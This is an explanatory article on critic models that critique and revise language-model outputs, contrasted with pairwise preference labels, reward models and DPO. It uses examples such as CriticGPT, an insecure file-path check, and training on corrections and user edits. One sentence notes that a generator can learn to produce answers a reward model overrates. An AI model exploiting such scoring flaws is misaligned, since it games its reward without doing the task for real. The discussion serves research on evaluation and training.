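# Critic models that correct outputs, and how correction differs from pairwise preference labelling

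## What a critic model is asked to do

A critic model is a language model that takes in a question and an answer, and produces a judgement of the answer's quality, a written account of what is wrong with it, or a better version. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, write both as conditional probability distributions. The generator π(y | x) turns a problem x into a solution y, and the critic Q(c | x, y) turns the problem and the solution into feedback c. One model can do both jobs by answering and then reviewing its own answer, which researchers call self-correction.

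Developers want critics partly because training chat assistants relies on people comparing answers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how, as ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler, the people who compare its responses have more trouble spotting them. A critic can help with the comparison or do it alone, which only requires telling which answer is better. It can also help repair an answer, but repair requires finding the error and removing it, so a critic could be good at comparing answers and poor at repairing them.

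In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning, which is a model that estimates value. It outputs a number predicting how much reward the model being trained (the "actor") will receive, and the training algorithm uses that number to work out which of the actor's choices deserve credit. In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022), for example, the critic learns which word choices are likely to lead to higher reward and adjusts the language model's probabilities for the next word. The critic in *CodeRL* (2022), a method for training models to write code, is closer to one that judges outputs. It predicts whether a program will fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass, but the training algorithm uses this prediction to distribute reward over the parts of the program. Xie and colleagues trained a critic that writes feedback and tried using a value network, the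 older kind of critic, to help train it, but they dropped the network because its estimates were too noisy.

### The tasks, by input and output

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI divided the work related to an answer into six tasks and trained each model on all six together. They worked mainly with questions that ask for a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The table adds a seventh task, ranking, the one that produces preference labels.

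| Task | Input | Output | Name in Saunders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | question | an answer | base task |
| Verdict | question, answer | yes or no: is the answer flawed? | critiqueability |
| Critique | question, answer | a statement of what is wrong | critique |
| Judging a critique | question, answer, critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | helpfulness |
| Critique-guided revision | question, answer, critique | a new answer | conditional refinement |
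| Direct revision | question, answer | a new answer | direct refinement |
| Ranking | question, two answers | which answer is better | none |

A verdict can be a score as well as a yes or no. Saunders and colleagues compute the score as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), using the probabilities the model gives to the two words. One can then rank two answers by scoring each separately and comparing the scores, and they did this to decide whether a revision should replace the original. But a ranking alone does not show whether either answer is correct.

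Their critique task also requires the model to produce a critique even when the answer is perfect, so something else, usually the verdict, must determine whether the critique is useful. Later critics often produce both a critique and a verdict. Xie and colleagues trained a critic that writes an analysis, then suggestions for improvement, then a final judgement of correct or incorrect. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026) writes a critique of a program along with a score between 0 and 1.

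Critiques vary a lot in how much of the correction they contain. Saunders and colleagues built some artificial tasks that show this. When the task is to add two six-digit numbers, the critique identifies a wrong digit and gives its right value, so a reader can correct that digit without redoing the sum. When the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, the critique identifies one clause that fails. This critique is valid, but whoever revises the answer still has most of the problem to solve, because changing a value to satisfy that clause may make others fail.

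### One function through every task

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, introduced CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code, and they illustrate it with a small security problem. The question comes from a user study by Perry and colleagues, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). It asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer, stripped to its working parts, does this:

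```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

The function works on ordinary inputs but can still open files outside `/safedir`. The call to `abspath()` turns `/safedir/../etc/passwd` into `/etc/passwd`, which the function rejects. But `startswith()` only compares characters, so `/safedir_old/keys.txt` gets through. So does a symbolic link, a file inside `/safedir` that points to a file elsewhere. Perry and colleagues graded a solution as secure only if neither ".." nor symbolic links could open outside files, so this one is partially secure at best. Their AI assistant often produced code that checked the start of the path without resolving the path first. Of the 33 participants with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution, compared with 29%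 of the 14 without it.

Suppose a second answer to the same question opens any path it receives without checking it. A preference label for the pair would correctly mark the `startswith()` function as better, but that function would still have its security hole.

A verdict of "flawed" on the `startswith()` function gives more information than the preference label, because it assesses this answer on its own rather than against another. But a programmer who trusts the verdict still has to find the fault.

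In its comment on the `startswith()` line, CriticGPT described the check as insecure, listed symbolic links and similarly named directories as ways to bypass it, and recommended `os.path.commonpath()` or a more robust check. A judge of critiques should mark that comment as valid and helpful. CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, though the question didn't require writing to them, and McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated the other issues in the code.

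Even the good comment falls short as a repair. According to the Python documentation's *os.path* page, `commonpath()` returns the longest sub-path that several paths share, so it compares whole directory names and shuts out `/safedir_old`. CriticGPT's suggestion, however, applies it to the paths that `abspath()` produced, and `abspath()` only normalises the text of a path. The function that eliminates symbolic links, as the Python documentation explains, is `realpath()`. A corrected function therefore needs both:

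```python
def get_file_object(path):
    safe = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([full, safe]) != safe:
        raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

A revision of the faulty function is critique-guided if the reviser had CriticGPT's comment while writing it, and direct if the reviser had only the question and the function and so had to find the flaw unaided. Both kinds of revision may produce the same output.

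The fault also occurs in real software. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records prefix-matching and symbolic-link faults in a server that gives AI models access to a user's files, and rates them as high severity. The security blog Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* post found that the source code checks paths with a `.startsWith` comparison.

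### Four outcomes of a revision

A revision can correct a wrong answer, leave a wrong answer wrong, keep a right answer right, or make a right answer wrong. By Perry and colleagues' grading, replacing the `startswith()` function with the `realpath()` version corrects a wrong answer. Following CriticGPT's advice exactly, by using `commonpath()` but keeping `abspath()`, leaves the answer wrong because the symbolic link still gets past the check. Starting from the `realpath()` version, only renaming a variable keeps the answer right, while changing the function back to `startswith()` to simplify it makes the answer wrong.

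Two rates follow from the counts:

- fix rate = (wrong to right) / (all answers that were wrong at the start)
- break rate = (right to wrong) / (all answers that were right at the start)

If a is the share of answers that were right at the start, the change in accuracy is exactly (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate. Starting accuracy matters more than one might expect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 openly downloadable models revise their own answers without outside help. One result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, can be usefully compared with one on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

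| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Right to right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy at the start | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Revision helps the smaller model greatly and hurts the larger one, even though their fix rates are the same and the larger model breaks far fewer of its right answers. This is because the larger model had few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that revision improves accuracy only when the fix rate exceeds the break rate multiplied by a / (1 − a), where a is the share of answers that start out right. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of answers start out right and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a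 reviser that breaks more than one right answer in nineteen lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

These rates depend on how the models are combined, so they shouldn't be treated as properties of one model. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the same problems again. It fixed 32 of 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of 419 right ones. With the roles swapped, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 and broke 10 of 173. The result of critique-guided revision likewise depends on both the critic and the reviser, and either a useless critique or an incompetent reviser can produce the same low fix rate.

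A critic that only gives verdicts has no fix rate or break rate. Reitich points out that a verdict doesn't change the answer, so there is no before and after to compare. One can still measure the critic's error rates as a classifier, by counting how often it passes wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

Papers use different denominators for these rates, so their figures can't always be compared directly. Zhang, Reitich and *S²R* (2025) follow the definitions above, dividing fixes by the answers that started out wrong and breaks by those that started out right. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses the same denominators but reports the share of right answers that stay right, which is one minus the break rate. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides by all attempts, as do the tables in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues,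 2024). The text of the Kumar paper mixes the two methods. It reports a fix rate of 14.5% of wrong answers, but the fall it reports in right answers spoiled, from 15.8% to 1.4%, is measured as a share of all problems. As a break rate, that fall is from about 30% to 2.3%.

Xie and colleagues define their two measures as shares of the initially wrong and initially right solutions, but their figures only add up as shares of all solutions. At the start 7.88% were right, then 4.73% went from wrong to right and 0.85% from right to wrong, which gives the 11.76% they report at the end. The 0.85% is therefore a break rate of about 11% among the solutions that were initially right.

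### Training terms and a short history

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with desired outputs, making those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, can come from a reward model, which developers usually train on preference labels, or from an automatic checker such as unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check whether it behaves as intended.

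A model trained to maximise a score may drift into odd text that happens to score well. Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, typically the one that training started from. Kumar and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as reward − β × D<sub>KL</sub>, where D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

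In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on critiques, verdicts and revisions that people had written. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, which also takes a question and an answer and produces a critique, but they trained it by reinforcement learning on human ratings and worked on code instead of summaries. That September, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to revise its own answers, without a separate critic. In February 2025, Xie and colleagues trained a separate critic, rewarding it when the generator's revised program passed its tests. By December 2025, critics were in everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe an OpenAI code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code, and they write that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was not fit to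 deploy.

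## How pairwise preference labels are collected and used

Developers were training models on preference labels years before they trained critics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used them to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to a language model that summarises Reddit posts. Their procedure is still the basic one:

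1. Draw two answers to the same question. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current model, from the version they started with and from human writers.
2. Have a person pick the better answer. Today another language model often does this instead.
3. Fit a reward model to the picks.
4. Train the generator by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Developers can then repeat the steps with answers from the improved generator.

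### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is often a copy of the generator with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r. Nobody observes the "true" value of r, only people's choices, so step 3 needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the labelled pairs:

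loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that a rater picks A. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores more when the rater's pick was less probable. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of 0.31 if the rater picks A, which moves the scores further apart, and 0.69 if the rater picks B, which moves them towards each other.

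Raters make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. They counted an answer of "equal" as half a vote for each clip and threw out the pairs that raters couldn't compare.

The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the label exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the generator that step 4 should produce. The labels therefore give the reward model no threshold above which an answer counts as correct.

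Step 4 trains the generator to maximise the reward minus the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from answers that resemble the reference model's, and its scores are less reliable on other kinds of answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning, which they call direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from the goal of step 4, whose best solution has a known form. The ideal generator takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e<sup>r/β</sup>, where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Turning that around gives the reward in terms of the generator:

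r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π<sub>ref</sub>(answer)] + a term that depends only on the question

Here π is the probability that the generator gives to the answer and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's probability. The last term is impractical to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. With A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one, this leaves a loss that one can apply to the generator directly:

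loss = −log sigmoid(β log [π(A) / π<sub>ref</sub>(A)] − β log [π(B) / π<sub>ref</sub>(B)])

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the generator orders the pair wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. At the start, the generator is identical to the reference model, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, reaching the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example means making A about 3,000 times more probable relative to B than it was at the start. A shift of only 4% per word over 200 words is enough, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.

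This loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. This can happen because the same network computes both probabilities and the answers often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's.

### What a label carries and what it omits

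*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) points out that a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, whereas a score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values. A predictable choice carries less, averaging 0.47 bits per label if raters pick the same side 90% of the time. Allowing "tie" as a third option raises the maximum to 1.58 bits.

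The preference label for the earlier pair of file-opening functions doesn't indicate that both are insecure. It also omits which line of the better function is at fault, why comparing characters is unsafe there, and how to fix the check. A generator trained on this pair learns to favour an insecure function over a worse one.

The label also leaves out the rater's reason. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a website where people submitted data, voted between two reports analysing it, and could tick reasons for their vote. Among the 1,751 votes with reasons, 60.9% cited completeness, 48.5% accuracy and 31.8% better charts. These reasons can favour different reports. In 37 comparisons, three language models that judged the same reports agreed that one had the better figures and the other was more correct, and people chose the more correct one only 40.5% of the time. The sample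 is small, and "more correct" is the models' opinion, but a reward model fitted to those 37 votes would learn to favour better charts over correctness.

More information disappears when a reward model combines many raters' labels. If half of them want a short answer and half want a long one, Bradley-Terry gives the two answers equal scores, as it would if nobody had a preference. Disagreement between raters is common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found opposing judgements on 45.6% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair.

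### The case for comparisons

The main advantage of preference labels is that they are quick to collect. McAleese and colleagues hold that judging an answer is typically faster and easier than writing an ideal one. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, while the contractors who wrote critiques of code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes. The ratio between these times means little, however, because anyone who compares two programs properly has to read both. People can also judge things they couldn't demonstrate, such as how a simulated robot should move its joints to do a backflip.

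Comparing items was also faster and less error-prone than scoring them in all seven tasks that Shah and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 100 participants. Some gave a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers converted the numbers into rankings to count errors in the same way for both groups. When the task was to estimate distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time and took 84 seconds, while people who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time and took 305 seconds.

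Two of the tasks, rating advertising slogans and rating the relevance of search results, had no right answer, so Shah and colleagues measured how often raters disagreed. When raters compared items instead of scoring them, disagreement fell from 31% to 29% for slogans and from 27% to 22% for search results. These tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's answer, and comparison had a modest advantage in them. McAleese and colleagues likewise cite evidence that ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate occasions, which is why their contractors rated four critiques of the same code side by side. One person may give a critique 5 out of 7 where another gives it 6, but this matters much less if each person only has to put the critiques in order.

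### Getting past the two answers

A pairwise preference label records only which of two answers a rater preferred, so it can't supply the right answer when both are wrong. If a developer uses a corrected answer as the preferred one in a pair, the new content comes from whoever wrote the correction. Training on many labels can still lead a generator to produce much better answers than the ones raters saw.

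The reward model can score answers that nobody has compared. If raters keep preferring whichever clip shows a simulated robot rotating slightly further, the reward model learns to give higher scores to more rotation. Reinforcement learning then finds movements that rotate the robot further than any so far, and raters compare clips of those movements in the next round. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way with about an hour of human feedback, without writing a formula for a backflip.

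Preference labels also helped a summarization model surpass the human-written summaries it first learned to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues trained the model by imitation, then on preference labels. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model trained only by imitation. The danger is that the generator can also learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a problem that limits best-of-N selection as well.

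### How well models predict human preferences

A reward model or a model acting as judge stands in for a human rater, so it should pick the answer that a person would. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with the simple Bradley-Terry loss. Their best two, each with 8 billion parameters, matched human choices 77.3% and 79.8% of the time on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences. The earlier reward models and judges they compared, including GPT-4o, scored between 59% and 68%.

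The improvement came from better labels. Liu and colleagues selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. When they added 12 million unselected pairs instead, the reward model did no better than the one they started from. In the same study, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels from people who also had written guidelines, search engines and help with running code raised it by 3.2. This weakens the argument from cost, because the most useful labels came from raters who put in the effort to check.

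General-purpose models are less accurate judges when they have not been trained on the relevant preferences. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each agreed with the human vote on 66% to 67% of 500 pairs. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight leading models to compare chatbot answers that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. After DPO training on human labels, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, predicted people's choices better than all eight.

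A model can't realistically be expected to match human preference labels perfectly, because people disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of preference labels. If a share p of people prefer the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.63 when p is about 0.75. So even a model that always chose the majority's answer would match one person's label on that dataset at most about 75% of the time.

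A judge can therefore agree with the majority more often than people agree with each other, even if its judgement is no better than theirs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model matched the majority's view of which argument was better 72% of the time, although pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling the labels of raters who disagree often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans. Easy pairs can also make judges look better than they are. The 97.5% agreement in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes from pairs where people gave the better answer an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse one 0.12.

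Code is harder, and the way a judge compares two programs makes a considerable difference. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-32B predict which of two programs people had preferred, or whether they had called it a tie. The model first writes criteria for the task, then compares the programs on each one. The method splits tied criteria into finer ones, repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and drops any verdict that changes. A final step weighs the remaining verdicts. The model also receives written guidance, drawn from other examples, on where its judgements tend to differ from people's.

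| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the first program | 45.0% |
| Criteria, scoring each program separately | 51.2–55.0% |
| One overall comparison, no criteria | 60.4% |
| Criteria, comparing the programs on each | 61.8% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

A simpler system that scored the programs separately reached 47.5% to 50.3%, which was worse than using no criteria. Comparing the programs on each criterion gained only 1.4 points over the single overall comparison. Much of the remaining gain came from the guidance, which by itself raised the score for the overall comparison to 64.4%.

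One of Li and colleagues' examples shows that a judge can choose the better program and still miss the main fault in the other. The task was to print Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row turns on or off depending on its own state and its two neighbours'. The overall comparison favoured the first program because it was simpler. The full method chose the second for its coloured output, its handling of the row's edges and its stable layout. The second program also applies the rule correctly in all eight possible cases, while the first gets three wrong and prints a single diagonal line where Rule 30 should produce a spreading triangle. Li and colleagues' explanation of the choice leaves out this error, which anyone correcting the program would have to fix first.

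## What a corrected output adds as training data

Unlike a preference label, a corrected Rule 30 program would show a generator what to write in the three cases the original gets wrong.

A developer can use supervised fine-tuning to train the generator to imitate the corrected answer. The developer can also pair the old and new answers as preference data, where the two differ mainly in the fault. For instance, the corrected file-opening function differs from ChatGPT's only in how it checks the path. Two functions that a generator wrote separately would also differ in variable names, comments and error messages, and the label doesn't indicate which of these differences mattered.

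A checked correction always implies a preference label, because the new answer is known to be better than the old one. Both answers in a labelled pair may be wrong, so a preference label doesn't always provide a correction. If a revision hasn't been checked, it may be worse than the original, and the original should then get the preferred label.

### Corrections as choices from a larger set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a way to compare the two kinds of feedback formally. They write about robots that learn what people want, and they treat every piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options:

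P(choosing c) = e<sup>β r(c)</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>β r(c′)</sup> over every option c′)

Here r is the reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. This is not the β that sets the penalty strength in reinforcement learning. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

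Someone comparing two answers chooses between the two shown, while someone correcting an answer chooses from all the edits they could have made, including no edit. Those possible edits aren't listed, so learning from a correction requires an assumption about what they were.

The file-opening function makes a small example. Its path check needs two changes, `commonpath()` in place of `startswith()` and `realpath()` in place of `abspath()`. That gives four versions: A has neither change, B only `commonpath()`, C only `realpath()`, and D both. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one version is acceptable, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the others, and starts with no idea which. With β = 2, its beliefs change as follows:

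| Feedback | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A rater prefers D to A | 6% | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| An editor changes A to D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 71% |

The rater's choice gives no evidence about B or C, because the rater wasn't offered either. The editor could have settled on B or C but didn't, so the edit is evidence against both. In general, an error-free choice from N equally likely options provides log<sub>2</sub> N bits of information, which is 2 bits for four options and about 10 for a thousand. A comparison provides at most one bit.

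Now suppose D is the acceptable version, but the editor has never thought about symbolic links, changes A to B and stops. A learner that assumes the editor could have chosen any of the four versions will put 71% on B and only 10% on D. If it treats the edit only as a comparison of B with A, it will put 44% on B and 25% on D. Jeon and colleagues call feedback interpreted as this kind of comparison "improvement", and they warn that a learner can draw worse conclusions if it guesses the wrong set of options. Treating an edit as a preference label discards information, but it misleads the learner less when the editor stops early.

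Lowering β also makes the learner more cautious. Jeon and colleagues show that a low β describes someone who settles for options that are, on average, much worse than the best. At β = 0.5, after the edit from A to B, the learner would put 35% on B and still have 22% on D. But a lower β only allows for random errors. If every editor overlooks symbolic links, more edits will make the learner surer of B.

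Even a perfect correction gives no information about features that all the possible edits share. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room to a goal and a person nudges its path away from a rug. The nudge shows that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not that they want it to reach the goal, because every nudged path still ends there. Similarly, someone who fixes a line of code does not necessarily endorse the program's design.

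### Imitating revised answers

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic assistant first on revisions and then on preference labels. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a language model wrote the rest. The revision phase had five steps:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt.
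2. The researchers' instructions ask it to critique its answer according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random.
3. The model rewrites the answer with the critique in view.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains a fresh model to give the revised answers directly, without the critiques.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and revises it to advise against getting into the neighbour's wifi. To keep the assistant useful, Bai and colleagues also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

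In the labelling phase, the new model wrote two answers to each provoking prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to these 182,831 labels and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the assistant less harmful after the revision phase than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the labelling phase, it was less harmful than either. The revisions were still useful because reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the assistant sometimes writes, and imitating the revisions made harmless answers common before reinforcement learning began.

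The critiques may have contributed little. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Small models produced better-scoring revisions when they wrote a critique first, but the difference almost vanished for large models. The revision request already included an instruction to remove harmful content, which may have been enough.

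Critiques written by people made a clearer difference in summarization. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), annotators described the most important shortcoming of model-written summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one that best followed the critique. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

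On a separate set of posts, 30.8% of direct revisions and 49.6% of critique-guided revisions fixed the main fault that the annotator had pointed out. Picking the best of five raised the rate to 57.4%, so about four in ten training targets probably still had that fault.

The model fine-tuned on revisions nevertheless improved. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the model that wrote the original summaries and 28.9% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so its lead over the model trained on human summaries could be due to chance. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that revisions are easier to imitate than human summaries because GPT-3 already assigns their wording a higher probability.

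Preference labels worked better than revisions in this study, but using them took more computation to generate each summary. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model. The selected summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model. Picking the best of 64 from the model trained on revisions did better still, and people preferred those summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time.

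### Training on the original and the correction together

Imitation uses only the revised answer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the original, as the rejected half of a preference pair. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo improved each answer while changing as little as possible. The researchers built three other sets of pairs from the same prompts and trained Llama on each set with several loss functions. They tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, where Llama scored 41.45% before this training.

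| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Overlap in wording | Gain with DPO | Gain with best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's original | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Judge's pick of two Llama answers | the other | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Judge's pick of two answers by other models | the other | 18% | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 |

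GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the top and bottom rows, so its greater ability can't explain the difference between them. But only its revisions stayed close to Llama's answers. Imitating the revisions without using the originals gained at most 0.65 points, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two.

The choice of loss mattered as much as the data. APO-zero, the loss that gained 7.65 points, separately raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them. With DPO, training on judge-picked pairs worked clearly better than training on revisions.

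The advantage over judge-picked pairs is also less secure than it appears in the table. Each gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on that same benchmark. On a later version of the benchmark, revisions gained only slightly more than judge-picked pairs, 5.95 points against 5.35. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, judge-picked pairs gained 7.63 points and revisions 5.08.

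Corrections avoid one problem with ready-made preference data. About 80% of the preferred answers in the third row came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so making those answers more probable could make Llama worse. A correction starts from the generator's own answer, so a successful correction is better than what the generator wrote.

Pairs can differ by even less. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote those passages one at a time, from left to right, and each version formed a preference pair with the next. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary rankings or on pairs with a complete rewrite.

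### Learning from users' edits

People who use writing and coding assistants routinely correct drafts for their own purposes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, 2026) point out that each edit supplies a target to imitate, a preference pair, and a penalty that grows with how much the user had to change.

In the experiment comparing these uses, Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and emails, and Qwen3-32B played a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. The simulated user was either thorough, editing each draft to satisfy every preference for that kind of text, or lazy, editing for only some of them. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, Llama wrote 200 new drafts for a thorough user. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

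| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, lazy edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, lazy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating lazy edits barely improved the summaries, as Misra and colleagues' theory predicts. They prove a bound on how far imitation can fall short of the ideal generator. Part of that bound depends on how often a user reaches the ideal answer in one edit, and more data doesn't shrink that part. The corresponding bound for DPO has no such term, provided that users change worse answers into better ones more often than the reverse, by a ratio that reflects how much better the new answer is.

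With thorough edits of summaries, however, DPO did worse than no training, and its models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Combining the two losses worked far better on summaries, much as APO-zero did for contrastive revisions, but gave almost no benefit with lazy edits of emails.

Real users may be harder to learn from than simulated ones. The method treats an unedited draft as needing no correction, but a person may also leave a draft alone because it is too poor to be worth fixing.

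### Training a generator on its own guided answers

A generator often answers better when it can see a critique. Several methods from 2026, which researchers call self-distillation, train it to answer equally well without the critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a question, read a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and answer again. They then trained Llama to give the second answer from the original question alone.

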